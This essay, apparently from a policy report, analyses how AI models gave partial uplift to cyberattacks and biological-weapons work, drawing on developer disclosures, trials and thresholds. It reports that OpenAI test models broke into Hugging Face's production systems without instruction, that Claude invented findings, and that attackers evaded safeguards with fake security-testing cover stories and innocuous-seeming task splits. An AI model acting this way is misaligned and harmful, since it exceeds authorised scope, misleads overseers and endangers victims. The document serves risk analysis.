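Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand money to keep it private. Anthropic doesn't say which Claude model the agent ran on. In about a month, the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The stolen data included patient records, bank details and export-controlled defence documents.

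The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods, rules for choosing targets, and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through networks, and disguised hacking tools as Microsoft software. It then analysed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and sometimes more.

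Anthropic has described the criminal's role in two ways. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". But in November, Anthropic wrote that the attacker had started from compromised remote-access accounts and that people were "very much still in the loop". On the second description, Claude provided partial uplift, because a person supplied the access and direction while the model did much of the work that would otherwise have needed a team.

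Anthropic doesn't report how many victims paid. If all 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. That total excludes the cost of repairing systems and any harm to the people whose records the criminal stole. It is still a large sum for one person to demand in a month, and a $500,000 payment could be a serious loss for a small clinic or charity.

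### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

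Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and deciding which data to keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

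The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign because the activity was sustained. A safeguard that judged each request separately could easily have missed it, so the argument that blocking any one step stops an attack is less reassuring.

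Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it is a smaller obstacle for a group with competent people who can check its work.

Anthropic's 80% to 90% figure is an inference from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It measures Claude's share of the work, not how much the campaign's success depended on Claude, and a few minutes of human judgment at the right moment may matter more than hours of scanning. The group also relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools, so Claude mainly coordinated existing methods and ran them quickly.

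Outsiders had little evidence to check the account against. Anthropic didn't name the victims, explain how it had linked the group to China, or publish indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that let other defenders look for the same intruder. An AI company also has a commercial interest in showing how capable its product is. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary on OpenAI's later disclosure about Hugging Face, advises scepticism toward any such claim until someone independent has corroborated it. But Anthropic also published several details that made its model look worse, including the invented results.

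### Criminal and state operations in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much more detail, covering operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its more capable models. The table summarises five of the operations.

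| Attackers | What people did | What the AI did | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state espionage group | Chose each target and refined the automated workflows | Ran phishing campaigns, rebuilt malware that security products had detected, and ran commands in victims' networks | Stole email from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
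| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal data-theft group | Set general goals and made extortion demands | Examined each victim's systems, wrote and ran scripts, and extracted data | Stole more than a terabyte from a technology provider, and the data of about 200 customers of a software company |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Built the workflows and took part in intrusions | Searched for flaws in security products, wrote exploits, and scouted networks | Targeted about 50 organisations; took student data from one company and citizen records from a government agency |
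| Russian-speaking criminal actor | Set the scope for each target | Looked for weaknesses and tried to exploit them, at times without supervision | Stole an AI vendor's access keys and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days |
| One French-speaking political activist | Chose targets and directed the agents | Helped develop exploits and tools, and scouted networks | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data |

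These operations did more measurable damage than the two from 2025. One ShinyHunters affiliate collected sign-in tokens covering more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the attackers used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

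The political activist is the clearest example of one person working on the scale of a team. With Claude's help, the activist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, widely used software for running websites, and used it against at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions, and then built a service where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement, a harm that a financial estimate would mostly miss.

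Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group used Claude for vulnerability research around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month. The group also found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. It tried to exploit several governments' network and security equipment, but Anthropic doesn't report that the attempts succeeded.

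This group's work comes close to the abilities described in OpenAI's Critical threshold, but people designed the process, and the flaws may not have covered "all severity levels".

Anthropic writes of these cases overall that "autonomy and harm are separate axes". A person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Autonomy lowered the cost of an attack and allowed more attacks at once, but the damage also depended on the attacker's choice of target and the data that target held. A threshold based on what a model does without people would therefore be a poor guide to which of these operations did the most harm.

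The intrusions mostly used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and attacks on unpatched equipment. According to Anthropic, no operation depended on an entirely new kind of technique, though some of the flaws the attackers exploited were new. Most of these attacks would therefore not count as "novel strategies" under OpenAI's Critical threshold.

A larger sample suggests that help with one part of an attack is common. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, the most common use was making offensive tools, and about 560 of the accounts (67.3%) had used AI to write malware. An account that only wrote malware may still have contributed to someone else's successful attack,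 but the percentage doesn't show how often that happened.

Anthropic is still the main source for these cases. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that people often supervised the operations rather than carrying them out themselves, but attributed the finding to Anthropic. This time, however, the company published indicators of compromise for several operations. It also noted that in July Microsoft had described part of the Russian operation, a scheme to steal data from hotel guests. These details make the 2026 cases easier to check than the 2025 espionage campaign.

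### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service during an internal OpenAI test of cyber ability. Nobody had told the models to attack the company. One was Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity in a system card dated 9 July. The other was an unreleased research model of comparable scale.

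Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models ran their own code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The company's security team detected and stopped the intrusion before learning whose models were responsible.

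The known damage was limited, but the models had gained the kind of access that a hostile intruder could have used to disrupt a service or steal much more.

#### Which model did what

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to a combination of models including Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It later clarified that the pre-release model was a research prototype never intended for release. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identified that prototype as the main driver of the intrusion.

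OpenAI's accompanying technical report attributes the main chain of compromises to the research model. Sol's part was smaller. One agent running on Sol reproduced an exploit, ran code on a production server and obtained temporary credentials, but failed to gain broader access. Another copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one. A third read ten protected rows of data with a credential it had received through the agents' shared communications.

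This division is compatible with Sol's rating, because OpenAI doesn't report that Sol carried out the whole intrusion alone. It also shows how a model can contribute to an attack when something else supplies the missing steps. Here, that was mainly a more capable model, but a skilled person could play a similar part. The incident doesn't show how far Sol would have got with a human partner, or without the research model.

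METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, as reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Some had computing budgets far beyond what OpenAI offers customers. The outcome therefore reflects many attempts and shared discoveries, and is weaker evidence of what one agent could do in one attempt.

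#### Whether the intrusion met the Critical threshold

Several outside experts thought the unreleased model might have met OpenAI's Critical criteria. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…*, quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI as saying that it looked "awfully like" a model that did. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed on a plain reading of the policy. But Johnson added that the exploits might not satisfy the phrase "all severity levels", since OpenAI might require more severe ones, such as those that give deep control of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating.

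The second route to Critical, which concerns novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, is just as hard to apply. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". The threshold also uses the word "hardened", but OpenAI was drawing a lesson for defenders in that passage, not applying its policy. SANS Internet Storm Center considered the techniques mundane and only the autonomy new. OpenAI hasn't published a definition of "novel strategy" that would settle whether a new combination of familiar techniques counts as one.

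On 7 August, OpenAI repeated that it had assessed Sol as High rather than Critical, and said that Astra had played no part in exploiting Hugging Face. OpenAI later described Astra as its first model at the Critical level, which implies that it never rated the research model Critical. The company had no plans to release the research model, but the rating still matters because the safeguards for Critical apply during development.

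To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and turned off the systems that block dangerous requests. It says its production safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The intrusion is therefore poor evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with Sol, but much better evidence of the models' underlying ability, which is what a capability threshold is supposed to measure.

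The facts of this case are better established than those of the others, because the victim and the developer each investigated. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings. METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, although OpenAI had commissioned it and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. Axios reported that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, in which models under test had reached real systems.

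#### Whether earlier tests had implied it

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, argued that the models' ability to do this should not have been a surprise, even if nobody could have predicted the details. Epoch AI pointed to several independent tests, including those AISI and Irregular had run on Sol. Other evaluations had shown that leading models could combine several exploits to gain more and more access. Epoch AI concluded that a successful attack of this kind was to be expected with safeguards disabled.

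Epoch AI wrote this before OpenAI had identified the research model as the main driver, and its evidence concerned other models. The argument still holds up reasonably well, because OpenAI had described the research model as more capable than Sol. OpenAI had also made a similar point in its first statement, that the incident showed abilities measured in tests carrying over to the real world.

But OpenAI had used many of the same test results when it rated Sol below Critical. If those results already implied that models like Sol could help break into a well-known technology company, the rating never ruled that out. Such an intrusion could fit within High, which covers automated operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. The incident is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI misrated Sol, and stronger evidence that real breaches are possible below Critical.

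### How much harm AI added, and what nobody saw

None of these cases shows how much damage the attackers would have done without AI. Anthropic says it tries to measure uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it doesn't give an estimate of the harm with and without Claude. It judges that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, which is an informed opinion that hasn't been tested against a comparison group.

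How much Claude added probably varies from case to case. Criminals were stealing and selling data in bulk long before they had AI agents, so ShinyHunters affiliates might have breached some of the same companies anyway, only more slowly. A lone activist seems less likely to have got into 14 organisations unaided. Claude added two break-ins if the activist could have managed 12 alone, or ten if only four, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't show how many the activist could have managed. When an intruder would have succeeded anyway, Claude may mainly save them time, which adds harm only if they use it to attack someone else.

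The total damage is also hard to estimate. The reports mostly count organisations, records and gigabytes, which are a poor measure of money lost or people hurt. Some claims come from the attackers. Intruders at an energy company, for instance, said they could remotely control the charging of electric cars at customers' homes, but Anthropic doesn't report that they did.

Anthropic's published cases include only some of the failures. The Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Such details give some idea of how often attacks work within a single operation. But Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse, so an attacker who gave up after an hour would probably not appear. The activist succeeded against 14 of 42 targets, or one in three, but that rate can't be assumed to hold for everyone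 who tries to hack with AI.

Successful attacks can go unseen too. Anthropic can observe only the use of its own models, and some attackers hide that use. The activist ran the campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the traffic blended in with legitimate use. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer has no such record of what they do. Even OpenAI, which had the records of its own test, didn't connect its models to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, a week after the intrusion peaked and four days after the victim announced it.

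## Partial help with biological weapons

The main fear with biological weapons is that a single successful attack starts a pandemic, whereas cybercrime can do serious damage through thousands of small attacks. Most failed attempts at a biological attack would probably hurt few people, so the danger depends mainly on the small chance that one attempt causes a catastrophe. Partial help from an AI model can multiply that chance even if it remains small.

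A model could add a great deal of risk even if the groups it helps almost always fail. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five groups a year try to cause a pandemic, each has a 0.1% chance of success, and a success would kill a million people. The expected toll is 5,000 deaths a year. A model that doubled each group's chance would add another 5,000, although each group would still have a 99.8% chance of failing. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such pandemic would rise from about 10% to 18%.

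The AI Lab Watch review relied on the hope that small-scale misuse will serve as a warning. There is also less reason to expect such a warning with biological weapons, because the first misuse that anyone notices could be the catastrophe.

### The biological thresholds and the gap between them

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower threshold for known weapons and an upper one mainly for new weapons. The table summarises OpenAI's definitions and those in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

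| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no one | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model, connected to equipment, completes the full cycle of making a regulated or new biological threat without people | Not stated |
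| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help with making or obtaining, and then deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Designing and deploying a new weapon, potentially as harmful as COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |

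The two lower thresholds suit partial uplift better than OpenAI's cyber thresholds do, because they describe help to a person and don't require the model to do the whole job. But they cover only people with basic training. A model that helped only experienced microbiologists produce known agents faster, or with a better chance of success, would meet neither of OpenAI's definitions, because these users are not novices and are not making anything new.

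OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 ties the High threshold to novices, but also lists direct uplift to experts working with known threats as "an additional concerning scenario". OpenAI says it built its safeguards with both in mind, and all three GPT-5.6 models are rated High in biology, so experts who use them face those safeguards too. The threshold's focus on novices matters more for a model that is useful to experts but too unreliable for novices, because the definition of High would not require safeguards for it.

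Anthropic's upper threshold used to cover more kinds of partial help. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, describes a later version as focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold again, and a model now meets it only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern" and, according to ConductAtlas, called the change a clarification.

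The change made a difference within weeks. In June, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 did not reach the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also wrote that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding might have been enough to meet a threshold about assisting expert-backed teams.

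The timing doesn't show that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid this result. The company restricted access to Mythos 5's more sensitive biology abilities anyway, and at launch it blocked almost all biology queries in Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. But developers have rarely said so directly that a model below one of their thresholds could significantly help dangerous people.

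### How developers set indicator scores

OpenAI thinks a main bottleneck for novices is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge, which people usually get from practice. Its four tests for High therefore require models to troubleshoot experiments or answer questions that depend on hands-on experience. OpenAI set the indicator for each test based on how well experts did.

| Test for High | Indicator | Basis for the indicator | Best GPT-5.6 score |
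|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts | 55.5% |
| Errors in published procedures, 108 questions | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | The most common expert answer to each question | 84.1%, counting refusals as successes |
| Errors in unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | 48.0% |

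The models passed three of the four indicators, and OpenAI rated them High as a precaution. It added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. That caveat is reasonable, because these tests compare a model with experts and involve no novices. A model can answer an expert's question correctly and still be unable to guide a beginner who doesn't know what to ask.

Anthropic similarly considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology planning tasks. Its September 2026 model, Mythos 5.1, scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the non-novel threshold.

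For Critical, OpenAI tests whether models can help design proteins and DNA, and it reasons about the indicators differently. Biological experiments are slow and expensive, and errors compound across steps, so a single step with a low success rate can hold back a whole project. OpenAI therefore expects a real change in what people can do only once the success rate at each step is fairly high. In one test, the indicator is producing better designs than a freely available tool 90% of the time, and Sol did so 13.7% of the time. In another, Sol's predictions correlated with laboratory results at 0.529, below the indicator of 0.600.

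The reasoning holds for a model that works alone. If a project has ten steps and the model succeeds at each one 30% of the time, it completes the project about six times in a million. At 80% per step, it completes the project about 11% of the time, and at 90%, about 35%.

A much lower score could matter when a capable team uses the model, because the team can do most of the steps itself and needs help only with those the team does badly. The high indicators therefore fit the part of the Critical threshold about a model that works without people better than the part about a model that enables an expert.

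### Trials of planning and computer-based work

Watching people use the models measures uplift more directly. Anthropic ran two planning trials on Mythos Preview, its leading model in spring 2026. In one, plans for virology work written with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety report. *CB Threat Models*, another outside summary, reports that the model probably crossed the threshold for non-novel weapons and could save even experts substantial time.

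These trials assessed only written plans, and a sound plan can still fail in a laboratory. A flawed plan can still be dangerous. Someone who could recognise and fix four serious errors might be much further along than without the model, though a beginner might never find them.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran a defensive exercise in which five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using AI models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which submissions were theirs, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

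This suggests that a model can make up for much of the difference between a trained biologist and a specialist in the relevant field. The evidence of how much is weak, because only five teams took part and none worked without the model for comparison.

AI models can also help novices a lot with tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with an expert baseline, they did better than experts who had only the internet. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice, so the novices were not making full use of them.

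### Trials in the laboratory

Results from laboratory work have been much less impressive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none of whom had ever worked in a biology laboratory, to carry out a common three-day procedure. Five, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, while the other five had only the internet. Three of the five with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

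If the model had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would have appeared about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the model's effect harder to isolate. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and consider the results consistent with uplift, but too limited to measure it.

A much larger trial took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into a group that had only the internet and a group that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus.

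The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be meaningful.

The models did seem to help people get further. The group with models had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. An analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

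One explanation is that beginners need tacit knowledge that a chatbot can't easily convey, which would fit with both groups rating YouTube as their most helpful resource. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, found that the models also often gave wrong advice, and that newer models are more accurate. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial may already understate what novices can do with current models. Only another laboratory trial could show whether better advice leads to more finished experiments.

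Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* argues that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Completion rates were low in Hong and colleagues' trial, which suggests that even fairly basic skills are hard to learn alone in eight weeks, but a determined person could take longer or get some training.

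### What a small or null effect rules out

Hong and colleagues' trial rules out a very large effect. Four of 77 people succeeded, so the true completion rate for novices like these was probably between 1% and 13%. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed for the study had predicted 27%. The AI of mid-2025 did not enable most beginners to do this work, even in an equipped laboratory with materials supplied.

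A moderate effect remains possible. On the main measure, the 95% interval includes both a 76% reduction in the chance of success and a rise to 2.6 times that chance. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An effect too small for a trial of this size to detect might not matter in ordinary medicine or education, but when one success could kill a million people, a doubling matters even if success remains very unlikely.

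Detecting such an effect gets harder as success becomes rarer. Researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would need about 23,500. No one is likely to run a laboratory trial on that scale, so trials can't settle whether a model doubles a very small risk.

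An average can also hide large benefits to a few people. If a model made a decisive difference to one person in 200, a group of 77 would include no such person about two times in three. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes criteria for deciding when uplift is material, including how often users succeed. For a catastrophic weapon, even a very low success rate could be too high.

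The trial may overstate the danger in other ways. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a complete project, all of which a real attacker would have to do, probably in secret.

Developers can also read too much into an inconclusive trial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of Beam, describes a small trial that compared Beam with a rival model, Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus, each using only one of the two models. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and there was a large outlier. The developer concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. But the comparison can't show this, because two equally helpful models would give the same result. The trial needed a third group that used neither model. The plans might have been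 poor enough to support the conclusion on their own, but the small sample makes it less certain.

### Whether an expert can supply the missing steps

The laboratory trials involved beginners, so they are weak evidence of what a trained person could do with the same help. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with university-level biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It adds that experts could use AI to work in neighbouring fields. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from the models, but they could check this on only one task, and all their participants were near-beginners.

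SecureBio's assessment of Sol supports the review's view. With the system's biological filters turned off, versions of Sol got the highest scores SecureBio had recorded on several expert-level tests. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could give substantial uplift to some actors, including experienced laboratory scientists with little computing experience. It also found important limitations in the model's judgment, communication and decisions about risk.

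For example, a laboratory scientist who lacks computing skills can do the physical work that the model can't, and the model can do much of the analysis. OpenAI's indicators for High instead measure whether a model could teach laboratory skills to a person who lacks them.

Anthropic's expert testers rate uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. At 2, the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. At 3, using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and at 4, it provides rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2. No tester has yet given a model a 4, which supports Anthropic's finding that its models fall short of the novel-weapons threshold, but a 2 already means partial uplift to experts. The ratings come from a small panel and can vary widely. Two of the three chemistry experts compared Mythos 5.1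 to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a 0.

How much a trained person can add to a model's help depends on what the model lacks. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and overstated what its designs could achieve. People who knew how to challenge the model caught these errors more often, while others kept working from them. An expert working on a known weapon may be able to correct enough of the model's mistakes to benefit from the rest of its help.

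People trying to make a new weapon are more likely to lack a good original idea or the judgment to choose between approaches. A team of recent PhDs may lack these too, which is why Anthropic's threshold refers to world-leading specialists. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produces new ideas and that its mistakes take expertise to catch. The first finding is the better reason for placing the model below the threshold, because the team in Anthropic's definition already has considerable expertise.

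The objection has limits. An expert who could already make a known weapon gains mainly time, and saving a few months matters less to someone planning a single attack than to a criminal planning hundreds. The time saved could still be decisive if the project would otherwise run out of money or be discovered first. The number of people with both the training and the intent is also probably small. But in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and says that frontier models could accelerate them.

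There is some evidence that trained people are seeking this kind of help. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research of concern (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Such research can have legitimate purposes, so the cases don't establish that anyone was trying to make a weapon.

Safeguards may also be less able to stop experts. OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, which frequent refusals or a ban would disrupt. Its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases in a deliberately difficult test. But safeguards have fewer chances to catch an expert who needs only one or two answers. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors also know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, which is easier for people who already work as researchers.

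## Whether other tools or better defence cancel the added harm

When an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital, a different model might have worked just as well. The hospital's suppliers may also have used AI to fix flaws that would otherwise have let attackers in. If either effect were large enough, a model could help attackers without making serious harm more likely overall.

### Marginal risk and OpenAI's clause

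Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to that from existing models and tools. The idea became central to a 2024 debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued for comparing these models with closed ones and with older tools such as web search. It found too little research to settle how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons. That July, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration made a similar comparison and recommended that the government monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them.

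OpenAI applied the idea to its own safeguards in its 2025 Preparedness Framework. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

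Fortune (2025) reported this clause as meaning that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does apply to Critical models, but it is narrower than Fortune's description suggests because it lets OpenAI weaken safeguards, not drop them. The first condition covers only severe harm, so a change that increased ordinary cybercrime could satisfy it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

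Even without the clause, the Safety Advisory Group has to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model is usually the best alternative for an attacker, because its developer can't monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. The table combines results on how far such models trail closed ones in cyber ability. They come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI's American counterpart CAISI (2026), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by Epoch AI's Barry.

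| Open-weight model | Closed model it matches | Measured on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI's narrow cyber tasks; CAISI reached the same result | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI's cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of early 2026 | The cyber index that Barry used | 6 to 7 months |
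| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Three newer ranges from AISI, with stronger defences | About 5 months |

Through most of 2025, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models. It thinks the gap has broadly held since July 2026. But closed models improved so quickly in 2026 that the models anyone could download became much more capable, even while staying half a year behind. The best closed models have since improved again. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range AISI had built.

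The number of months by which one model trails another can greatly understate the difference between them on one step of an attack. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, which was about to become an open-weight model. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. On ExploitBench, it scored 32%, well above GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never ran code of its choice on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading models did so on 20 of them on average.

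A skilled team without an exploit developer would need help with that last step. In July, Kimi K3 could not have provided it, so the argument that attackers could find the same help elsewhere did not apply to such a team. That argument became much stronger within weeks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, but experiments by Epoch AI support their view of the model's abilities.

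For attacks on small, weakly defended networks, attackers had alternatives earlier. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Some alternatives are also much cheaper. AISI put the cost of a long run on the range at about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far on the range, but a criminal with thousands of possible victims might prefer about 70 attempts with it to one with a Claude Opus model for the same money. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers are increasingly worried about these cheaper models.

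A model adds little for an attacker who can get equally good help elsewhere, at a similar cost and with no more interference. A rival's closed model is a weaker substitute, because the attacker still has to get around its safeguards. When OpenAI released Sol in July 2026, it was mainly attackers with easy targets who had such an alternative. By December, many of the people who might have wanted to misuse Sol had one.

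These estimates cover only cyber ability. AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other areas, such as biology.

### What a delay is worth

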